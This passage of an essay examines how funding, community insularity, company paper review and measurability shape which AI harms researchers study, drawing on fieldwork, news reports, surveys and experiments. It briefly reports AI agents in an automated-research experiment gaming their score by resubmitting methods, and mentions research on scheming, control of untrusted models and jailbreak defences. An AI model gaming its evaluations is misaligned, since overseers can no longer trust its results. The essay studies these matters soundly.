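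Nobody has measured whether this changed the research, either at the institute or among the people it funds. The institute had already done much of its best-known work on dangerous capabilities and on ways around models' safeguards, so the new name may have mostly described its existing priorities. Comparing its publications before and after the announcement would show how much work it dropped. Finding out whether British academics changed topics too would require an estimate of what they would have studied anyway. Academics in countries whose institutes kept a broader remit could serve as a rough comparison.

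In July 2025, after its remit had narrowed, the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Within six months, British researchers had therefore lost a possible sponsor for work on bias and gained one for work on alignment, a shift that total funding figures alone would not show.

### The next large change

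AI safety may soon receive much more money, partly because of the success of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* guesses that it will give $250 million in 2026, based on the $130 million in grants it had announced and its plan to give $1 billion across all its causes. Anthropic's public offering could also turn some of its staff into major donors. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new philanthropy but doesn't know how large it will be or when it will come.

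Donations like these make philanthropy harder to distinguish from company money. A foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI's share price has a reason to avoid funding research that could hurt OpenAI, even if nobody at the company reads its grant applications. However, the OpenAI Foundation lists AI's effects on young people among its interests. Companies have published almost nothing on people who become dependent on chatbots, so papers on that subject by the foundation's grantees would be evidence that company ties don't always steer research away from the company's products.

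Coefficient Giving's recent grants are large enough to help test whether a lack of money has held some subjects back. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK institute. It also approved at least $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped to develop research on AI control. Silva and Oduro found only two papers with control as their main topic in six years of conferences. If funding was the obstacle, there should be many more by 2028, including some by people who had never worked on the subject. If the increase comes only from Redwood's existing staff, the grant will have produced more control research without persuading other researchers to take it up.

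A smaller grant could provide better evidence of how funding influences research. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The decision took 12 days from the first conversation. Myers's results suggest that it takes a lot of money to get established researchers like these to change subjects. Their earlier papers are public, so it will be easy to see whether they change direction and whether they change back when the money stops. Finding a comparison group will be hard, because mathematicians who decline an invitation may have been less interested in AI to begin with.

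## Fieldwork, interviews and accounts from inside companies

Grant records show when recipients got money, but not why they chose their topics. Interviews can reveal more about their reasons, although people may not know their own motives or may prefer to report the noble ones. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws partly on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism and related movements in California and England, and on 15 additional interviews about AI safety.

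Two of the people quoted made opposite choices. A graduate student in computer science at first rejected the arguments for AI safety because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how much the welfare of possible future people should count. A computer science professor said a better person might spend more time on AI safety, but he avoided the subject because "I would stop getting funding" and he could not support as many students.

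The student's account fits the simple explanation that researchers study what they think matters most. The professor's fits the funding explanation, but in an unexpected way, because ordinary academic funding kept him away from AI safety. Coefficient Giving now spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on the field, so a professor with the same worry might choose differently today.

Funders also change their minds. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explained why he would not recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. Open Philanthropy reversed that decision in 2015, after informal talks with researchers and investors who had warned publicly about global catastrophe. Karnofsky attributed the change to an open letter on AI and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He concluded that no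 academic field had the relevant expertise and nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and the institute's staff.

A few writers on AI risk therefore influenced the funder's priorities before its grants affected the field. The funder and its grantees would have shared many priorities even if no grant had changed a researcher's mind.

Effective altruists don't all agree about AI. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told Taillandier and colleagues that the movement's leaders cared more about existential risk than many of its members did. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose ideas helped inspire the movement, had reservations about putting extinction ahead of poverty.

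### How a community passes on its priorities

The best-known fieldwork on AI safety is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. They published it in 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups include effective altruists, people who study existential risk, and longtermists, who give great weight to the welfare of distant generations.

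*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, a method in which researchers observe a group's everyday practices. Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund to find out who does AI safety work. Effective altruists ran the fund, so starting there was bound to lead the team to many of them. If the team had started with researchers who published safety papers at NeurIPS, it would probably have met more people with no connection to the movement. The study can therefore describe how this community works, but not how much of AI safety research comes from it.

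According to Princeton CITP, the team looked at online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Each can influence which harms newcomers choose to study.

Online community-building includes career advice. The leading source is 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation whose website lists power-seeking AI first among the top problems to work on. The list also includes engineered pandemics, factory farming and climate change, but not discrimination or privacy.

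Effective altruists usually rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, which means how little work other people are doing on them. Suppose that one problem will kill a million people and 1,000 researchers already work on it. Another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and 100 researchers work on it. The second problem has an expected toll of eight million deaths. A crude version of the ranking divides each toll by the number of researchers:

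first problem: 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000

second problem: 8,000,000 ÷ 100 = 80,000

If the problems are equally tractable, one more researcher would do 80 times as much good on the second as on the first. Including future generations would make the gap far larger. But if the chance of extinction were one in ten million, the second problem would score only 8 and rank below the first. The method alone therefore doesn't favour extinction research, but a student who adopts it along with the community's estimates of the risk will usually reach the community's conclusion.

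Ahmed pointed out that 80,000 Hours used to present AI safety as neglected because everybody worked on ethics and nobody on existential risk. She no longer considers it neglected, because so much money has since gone into it. By 80,000 Hours' own reasoning, that growth should make AI safety less of a priority, unless people's estimates of the danger have also risen.

Newcomers also read the same books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord. They discuss these books on web forums, where researchers post work without peer review and others quickly build on it. Ahmed noticed that most newcomers came from a few subjects, mainly computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy. Many of them will have encountered the argument about extinction before they choose a research topic, and may know little about how sociologists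 or lawyers study harm.

Forecasts assign probabilities to harms that have never happened. Ahmed said that organisations in the community poll people on whether they expect AI to kill everyone, and pass the results to journalists and policymakers. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an interview with Ahmed and other contributors to the special issue, Hendrix (2024) recalled that US senator Chuck Schumer had asked people at a forum on AI for their probability of doom. Asking for a probability makes extinction easy to discuss in a policy meeting, but it leaves out harms that are hard to express that way, such as people losing control over decisions about their own lives. Within the community, staff at Open Philanthropy wrote that neither surveys of experts nor extrapolation from current progress could reliably predict breakthroughs in AI.

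Prizes pay people to work on a question that a funder has chosen. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead says the FTX Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI. Someone who thought the fund was wrong about AI could win, but they still had to spend months on the fund's question instead of, say, errors in welfare software. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead advised contestants to save their entries for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy.

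Some people join the effective altruism community without accepting its beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX money to take time off teaching and thought of it as just another grant. She said others wore effective altruist merchandise but said they only liked the community. Ahmed had also seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's links to effective altruism. An audit of such links would therefore miss some and count others that are weak evidence of what a person believes.

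Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed earnest, but she is a critic of the field. She previously worked at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of AI companies, and has argued that speculative risks take policymakers' time away from problems they could solve. Other critics go further. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) wrote that effective altruism was driving the research agenda of AI as a whole. That claim is too broad, at least for published research on harm, which includes many papers on fairness, privacy and accuracy.

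Émile Torres, another contributor to the special issue, spent ten years in these movements before turning against them. Torres told Hendrix that profit is at most half the reason the leading AI companies exist, because the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic drew on the movements' ideas about superintelligence. If that is right, we can't fully separate the companies' influence from their founders' beliefs. Torres added that some DeepMind staff reject those beliefs or don't know about them.

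### Insularity and the growth of interpretability

Celia Ford, a journalist who reports on AI safety, reached similar conclusions in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer in late 2025. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Ford had little to gain by criticising a community so close to that funder, which makes her account somewhat more credible.

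Ford describes researchers, funders and company staff who work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and often live together or date one another. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for a research team, told her that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. Hiring this way can close co-authorship networks to outsiders even if nobody intends it.

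Ford gives mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to particular parts of its network, as an example of a research topic that grew through such ties. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". His organisation has priorities of its own, so he is not a neutral observer.

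In 2024, the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a similar account from universities. They wrote that some language researchers had taken up mechanistic interpretability because students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to. Someone replying to the article on Transformer, who had supported teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, recalled a sudden increase in interpretability projects there in 2021 and thought that OpenAI's promotion of Olah's work had drawn many of them in.

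These accounts can't explain the popularity of interpretability as a whole. Juric and colleagues found that it was already driving the growth of AI safety papers by 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded. In Silva and Oduro's data, the share of safety papers on understanding models then fell as the field grew. Both counts cover much more than mechanistic interpretability, so company leaders and funders could still have changed which kind people studied.

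In the week of Ford's article, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. This may soon provide a better test of whether trainees and academics follow company leaders' tastes. If they do, they should start to leave the subject too. If they stay, they must have other reasons, such as how much a student can learn from a small model that anyone can download.

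A close community can also affect how researchers interpret their results. Ford quotes a 2025 paper that compares studies of scheming AI with studies from about 50 years ago that claimed to teach apes language. The paper takes the risk of scheming seriously, but warns that most scheming studies come from a small, overlapping group of people who already expect very capable AI soon and may read too much into a model's odd behaviour.

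### The community's defence

People in AI safety reply that they built their own institutions because universities didn't want them. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Saphra compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The professor who feared losing his grants independently supports this account. A field that began this way would look insular even if its founders had wanted more contact with other academics.

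Speed is another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the leading models have changed. Jacob Hilton, formerly of OpenAI, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers. People's beliefs about when AI will become dangerous can therefore affect where they publish as well as what they study.

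Speed is a less convincing reason for avoiding outside criticism, which needn't take three months. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences, they said they were too busy, but also that they didn't know how to write such papers and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a quicker remedy, a code under which researchers would document their methods and share their work publicly so that outsiders could check it.

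Some readers of the article in Transformer defended the field. One said the criticism was a few years out of date because safety organisations now look for recruits well beyond effective altruism, for example through BlueDot's LinkedIn advertisements. Another said that most participants in MATS, a leading training programme for safety researchers, publish at a main conference, and that the others do work academics don't find interesting. If that reader is right, counts of conference papers may show little research on catastrophe partly because reviewers and authors disagree about what is interesting.

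The reader who called the criticism out of date also doubted that universities would do better in a fair comparison. Fieldwork on one community can't settle that. University departments also hire people they know and pass on their own tastes, so studying only the AI safety community will make these habits look more unusual than they are.

### Fieldwork on AI ethics

Ahmed's team deliberately left AI ethics researchers out of their study, but the special issue in which it appeared offers some evidence about that field. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher. Burrell, who places herself roughly in the AI ethics community, had seen a conference reject one of her own. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had objected to referring to power explicitly or being too negative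 about the research community, even at venues that mix computing with other subjects.

If they are right, the norms of these venues affect which harms ethics researchers can write about, just as the norms of machine-learning conferences affect safety researchers. But authors are poor judges of why reviewers rejected their papers, and the reviewers may have had other objections.

The contributors then reviewed one another's papers. The editors described this as supportive, and had asked for the earlier reviews to take into account. The process still resembles what critics dislike about the AI safety forums, where people who share a view assess each other's work.

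The interviews by Bo and colleagues cover both fields and show how concern for reputation can limit what a researcher chooses to study. A student in a highly theoretical group avoided studies with human subjects because "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman". She wanted colleagues to accept her as a theorist and feared they would see research on people as women's work. Someone counting papers would see her theoretical work but not the studies she avoided.

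Other interviewees described distrust between the fields. One said that safety groups had "money and presence" at a conference meant to serve both fields. Another suspected that safety researchers were prejudiced against universities because they thought much of the good work had come from elsewhere. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, so the study provides little evidence about company ethics teams.

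For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues, one of them at Google, interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into technology companies' products. They struggled to get attention when everyone else was trying to launch a product. Their managers rewarded measurable progress, but ethical improvements can seldom be measured. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues whose help they needed. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

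This supports both the company explanation and the tractability explanation, because the companies' preference for measurable results made some harms harder to work on. But the interviews were about products, and a company could treat its research staff differently.

### How companies review research

Most large AI companies review papers before their staff publish them, for legitimate reasons such as protecting users' data and trade secrets. These reviews can also stop or soften research on harm. The best-known dispute over this was between Google and Timnit Gebru in 2020.

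Gebru and her co-authors, who included the linguist Emily Bender, had written that very large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from the internet and can mislead readers. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for review only a day before it was due and had left out research on making models more efficient and less biased. Google said Gebru had resigned, while Gebru said the company had fired her. FAccT published the paper in March 2021.

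Google could have made its request because it disliked the paper's conclusions or because it thought the scholarship was poor, and the dispute alone doesn't show which motive was stronger. It does show that a review can put a researcher's job at risk, and Google's other ethics researchers almost certainly noticed that.

In late December 2020, a few weeks after Gebru left Google, Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters that the company had added a review for "sensitive topics" that year. Google told researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as facial analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, it had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A manager told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a paper on systems that recommend content. Google declined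 to comment, but stated on its website that its scientists had substantial freedom.

This is more direct evidence than the Gebru case that a company treated some harms differently from others. The listed subjects were central to AI ethics, and the consultation came before the research began. Facial analysis and the classification of people are fairly easy to measure, so difficulty in measuring them wouldn't explain a shortage of company papers on these subjects.

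By 2025, competition had become a more prominent reason for holding back research. In April, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and made it harder to get papers approved. Staff also said the company had blocked a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with a competitor's. Google DeepMind said its teams could still publish and contribute to wider research under the changes.

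Delays to protect trade secrets mostly hold back papers on how to build models, while blocking an unflattering comparison withholds evidence of a product's weaknesses.

At OpenAI, the dispute was about jobs. WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left in recent months. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team was caught between careful analysis and advocating for the company. People close to the team told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harm. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should work on solutions as well as publish research on difficult subjects, because the company puts the technology into the world. OpenAI said that its economists did rigorous work and that it had expanded the team's scope.

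Kwon's reply reasonably defends spending more on solutions, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the company was less willing to publish bad news than good news. A former OpenAI researcher made the same complaint to Transformer, saying that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

Company reviews may affect research most by discouraging researchers from starting some studies. A former OpenAI employee, whom Ford did not name because the employee feared retaliation, described a large group of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and that a researcher who expected a refusal would wonder, "Why would I pour all this time into it?"

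Suppose a company's researchers have ten ideas for studies that could embarrass it. They expect trouble, so they pursue only four, and the review then blocks two of those. An outsider with a complete list of blocked papers would count two, but eight of the ten studies are missing. Some of the six they didn't pursue might have failed anyway, so the review prevented at most eight studies.

These accounts are good evidence that company review can change what researchers study, because people in several companies describe the same process and some quote documents. They can't show how often this happens, since Google publishes a great many papers and only three cases are known. Unhappy employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to reporters, which exaggerates the problem, but those who quietly drop an idea may never mention it. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said he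 had been fairly well protected from commercial pressure, though he suspected this had since become harder. Estimating a rate would require a company's list of proposed projects as well as its published papers.

Besides reviewing papers, companies can change what gets studied by cutting the teams that would do the research. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*, noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems.

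### Who decides what outside evaluators can publish

In late 2026, two companies gave outside researchers more access to their work and some protection from this kind of control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

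OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators who can publish without a veto have one less reason to avoid an unflattering study. Redactions can still hide important details, and delays can keep a finding from coming out until after the model it concerns is released. Evaluators with these agreements are also still part of the AI safety community. According to Transformer, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy.

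None of the organisations named in the two announcements is known mainly for research on discrimination or privacy. That may just reflect which risks the companies wanted outsiders to examine first. But under OpenAI's terms, an evaluator who wanted to study whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it would first need the company to agree that the subject is in scope.

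## Surveys and experiments on problems that can be measured

Even a researcher with secure funding and no company lawyers reading her drafts has to choose a problem she can state precisely, test and finish. For example, she can test whether a chatbot gives different career advice to people with different names. Whether AI is weakening democracy may matter more, but nobody knows what experiment would settle it. A student who spends three years on the chatbot question will almost certainly learn something that others can check and build on, but she might have no findings after three years on the democracy question.

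Researchers who are rational, independent and worried about serious harms could still neglect them because they are hard to study. This explanation also fits the heavy use of automated metrics in both AI ethics and AI safety. But some problems are easier to measure than others partly because someone funded the work of making them measurable.

### Doable problems

American cancer researchers faced a similar choice in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura asked why so many of them had taken up the same approach within about ten years. She interviewed scientists, students and funders and observed laboratories. She found that scientists looked for "doable" problems, for which they could gather money, staff, skills, materials and an audience in time to publish. A virologist told her that funders would not support anyone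 who warned them to expect no progress within five years.

Molecular biologists offered their colleagues a package that made research problems doable. It combined the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer genes, called oncogenes, with standard recombinant DNA methods for testing it. Laboratories that adopted the package needed much less trial and error. The US National Institutes of Health spent $16.3 million on genetic manipulation in cancer research in 1977 and $194.4 million in 1987. By 1984, according to Fujimura, researchers were adopting the package mainly because so many others had.

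Many of them had chosen well, since research on oncogenes later led to drugs such as imatinib, which made one form of leukaemia a manageable disease. But the package also led many people to redefine cancer as a disease of DNA that called for these methods.

Fairness research has a similar package: a formula for fairness, a public dataset such as COMPAS or Adult Income, and a table comparing a new algorithm with earlier ones. A student who uses it can be fairly sure of getting a result.

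### How a rule can favour the less severe harm

Effective altruists make the choice explicit by weighing a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose one kind of software wrongly denies welfare payments to 100,000 people a year, and another wrongly denies loans to 10,000. Researchers spend $10 million a year on each problem. Data on loans are public, so doubling the spending would prevent 20% of the wrong decisions. Welfare agencies publish nothing, so doubling the spending there would prevent only 1%. A funder with another $1 million can estimate how many people it would help:

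people helped = people harmed × share prevented by doubling spending × (extra money ÷ current spending)

loans: 10,000 × 0.20 × (1 ÷ 10) = 200

welfare: 100,000 × 0.01 × (1 ÷ 10) = 100

The three terms stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. The rule favours research on loans, although the welfare software harms ten times as many people. If researchers spent only $2 million a year on welfare software, the extra million would help 500 people and the rule would favour welfare research instead.

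This is a sensible way to spend $1 million this year, but it assumes the 1% is fixed. If somebody persuaded the agencies to release their records and the figure rose to 10%, each extra million would help 1,000 people. A funder who ranked only the projects that were ready to start would keep paying for research on loans and never discover this.

### What safety researchers consider tractable

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, applied a version of this rule to technical research on AI "reliability and security". Three of the eight authors worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that produced the study of safety papers at three companies. The team divided the subject into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published on them. Only 53 took part. Of those who gave their background, about half were academics, and most of the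 others worked for companies or non-profits.

Respondents rated areas they knew, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), on two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances.

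The team multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. The team didn't rate neglectedness separately, though asking about additional money partly covers it. Because the definition of tractability includes the word "measurable", areas where progress is hard to measure were likely to score lower.

Respondents also gave high tractability ratings to most of the areas they considered most important. Of the 13 areas that scored at least 4.5 for importance, nine ranked among the 12 most promising, including tests for deception and for help with chemical or biological weapons. The other four concern protecting AI systems from intruders, theft and tampering. Respondents rated these less tractable, and they ranked between 23rd and 44th.

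Access control, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, for a total of 13.06 points and 44th place. Better tests of which values a model has learned scored 3.75 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, for a total of 15.94 points and 21st place. The less important problem again ranks higher under this rule. But only four people rated each area, and if one of them had rated access control two points more tractable, it would have come 26th.

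The scale also compresses differences in importance. Its highest rating is only five times its lowest, and a problem that could kill 200 people can score as high as one that could kill everyone. Tractability therefore counts for much more than it would if the calculation used actual numbers of people.

Silva and Oduro's counts of conference papers suggest that researchers write fewer papers on the areas that experts consider most tractable. If tractability explained which topics researchers choose, we would expect those areas to have the most papers. In the table, jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

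| Survey area | Importance | Tractability | Rank for promise, of 76 | Papers on the nearest topic, 2020–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception and scheming | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3 | 14 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 4.07 | 3.86 | 22 | 3 |
| Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 51 | About 415 (red-teaming) |
| Analysis of features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 60 | About 760 (all interpretability) |

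The categories match only loosely, and another area of interpretability, checking whether its methods work, ranked 13th. A crowded topic may score low because researchers have already done the easy work. The paper counts also leave out the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Even so, these experts' judgments of tractability are a poor guide to what gets published.

Fujimura's idea of doability fits the pattern better. The survey asked what $10 million could achieve, but a student needs to know whether she can finish a paper with the computers and models she has. She can study the internals of a small model that anyone can download, but testing the latest models for dangerous abilities may require a company's permission.

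The survey can't show whether ethics problems are less tractable than safety problems, because O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas with too few ratings, including all 20 under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They invited roughly similar numbers of experts in each category, and suggest that the many machine-learning academics among the respondents may have favoured topics popular in their own field. The definition of importance probably also discouraged ratings in the ethics areas, since few people who study biased hiring would expect to prevent 100 deaths.

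### What a formula leaves out

In ethics, the best-known evidence about tractability comes from guidelines. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 sets of AI principles and found that accountability, privacy and fairness appeared in about 80% of them. He observed that engineers had found, or could find, technical fixes for the most common issues. The guidelines seldom mentioned the hidden burdens of AI, such as the work of people who label data.

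This pattern doesn't show that technical fixes came first. Anti-discrimination and data protection laws are older than most of the tools, and engineers may have built the tools in response to legal requirements and public demand. Guidelines also record what organisations promise, which may differ from what researchers study.

In *Blind Spots in AI Ethics* (2022), Hagendorff argued that researchers had made explainability, fairness and privacy measurable by simplifying complex social ideas, and that they still neglected poorly paid data work, harm to animals and damage to the environment. Silva and Oduro counted few papers on data work, which supports him on that point.

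*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) explained that a fairness formula usually covers a program's output but leaves out the people who act on it. Suppose a program rates 100 Black and 100 white defendants as low risk, with equal error rates for both groups. If the judge detains 20 of the Black defendants anyway but only 5 of the white ones, the program passes a fairness test but the court still treats people unequally.

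They described four other traps. A tool that works in one setting may fail in another, and introducing it may change how people behave. A formula can't settle what fairness means when people disagree about it, or when it depends on whether a defendant can challenge the decision. The best solution may not involve technology. They wanted researchers to include people and institutions in the system they study, not to give up mathematics.

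Six years later, researchers had only partly followed this advice. In their review, Ghosh and Wilson found that half of the papers on bias still treated it as purely mathematical.

Formulas can also reveal things that a discussion in words would miss. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, proved that some common standards of fairness conflict. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants, in which 50 people from the first group and 20 from the second will be rearrested. A program flags people as high risk. In both groups it catches 80% of those who will be rearrested, and 80% of the people it flags are rearrested:

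| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will be rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of harmless people wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The program is equally accurate for both groups by two standards, but a harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged. No adjustment can make all three rates equal while the groups' rearrest rates differ, unless the program makes no mistakes. Expressing fairness in numbers showed courts and legislators that they have to decide which standard matters most.

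### Automated research on measurable failures

AI has made some measurable problems much easier to study. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten failures that existing benchmarks (standard tests with a score) measured. The failures included deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, as well as social bias and privacy violations, which usually count as ethics problems. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

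Five agents at a time worked on one failure. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. The team measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of the results. For example, closing 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. Closing 80% on one and nothing on the other gives zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on a single benchmark.

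For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

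An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. These figures exclude the cost of the computers that trained the models.

An agent also worked on a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent raised the model's score on a set of behavioural tests to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

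Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. They also point out that agents have no target to optimize when no benchmark measures a failure.

### Research proposals without a score

Much safety research has no benchmark. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether AI models could judge research proposals as experienced researchers do. A model wrote 135 proposals based on questions drawn from human-written proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them. The final test contained 92 pairs in which a researcher clearly preferred one proposal.

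The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 barely beat chance. None of the other models in the study, including Claude Opus 5, clearly beat chance.

The researchers' disagreements help explain why measurable problems are attractive. When they first rated the proposals, they agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time. After discussing the proposals in pairs, they agreed with researchers outside their pair 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. The 77% figure comes from also leaving out pairs of proposals with similar scores.

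If experts can't agree on which projects are better when the results can't be measured, reviewers and funders have a reason to prefer projects with measurable results. However, the researchers who rated the proposals in *TASTE* had only about six minutes for each one in the first round. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* doubted that the raters or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Real grant committees may agree more often than these raters did.

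### Whether automation will tilt agendas further

Nobody has measured whether automating research changes which harms people study, so any prediction is an inference from these experiments. The most likely direct effect is more research on failures that already have benchmarks. Suppose ten researchers write one paper each per year, six on measurable harms and four on other harms. If agents make the first six researchers ten times as productive and nobody changes topic, those six will write 60 papers a year, and the other harms' share of papers will drop from 40% to about 6%.

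Automation could also free people to study harms that are hard to measure. If three of the six researchers working on measurable harms switched, there would be 30 papers on measurable harms and seven on the others. Only 19% of the papers would still be on harms that are hard to measure, even though most of the ten researchers now studied them. Counts of papers will therefore exaggerate how far automation has shifted research toward measurable harms.

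Companies have a good reason to automate measurable work first. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), warn that when research is hard to supervise, AI-written results may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Under that arrangement, whoever builds the benchmarks would largely set the research agenda.

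Agents may also copy the priorities of existing research. In the sycophancy experiment, 98% of their methods belonged to one family from the existing literature. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with human research in four areas of AI, such as code generation. The agents were weakest at devising concrete approaches and better at finding directions that researchers already pursued. The benchmark gives higher scores to proposals that resemble human research, so an agent that proposed studying a neglected harm would lose points. But experts who didn't know who had written the proposals also gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, so most of the unusual ideas were probably weak.

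### Who makes a problem measurable

Funders choose which benchmarks to pay for. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Open Philanthropy gave $25 million in grants for benchmarks that test AI agents on real-world tasks. It also planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas, including testing whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has called for benchmarks even for tasks without a single verifiable answer, such as giving research advice. In *Research Projects*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists developing "foundational benchmarks and methods" as one of its aims.

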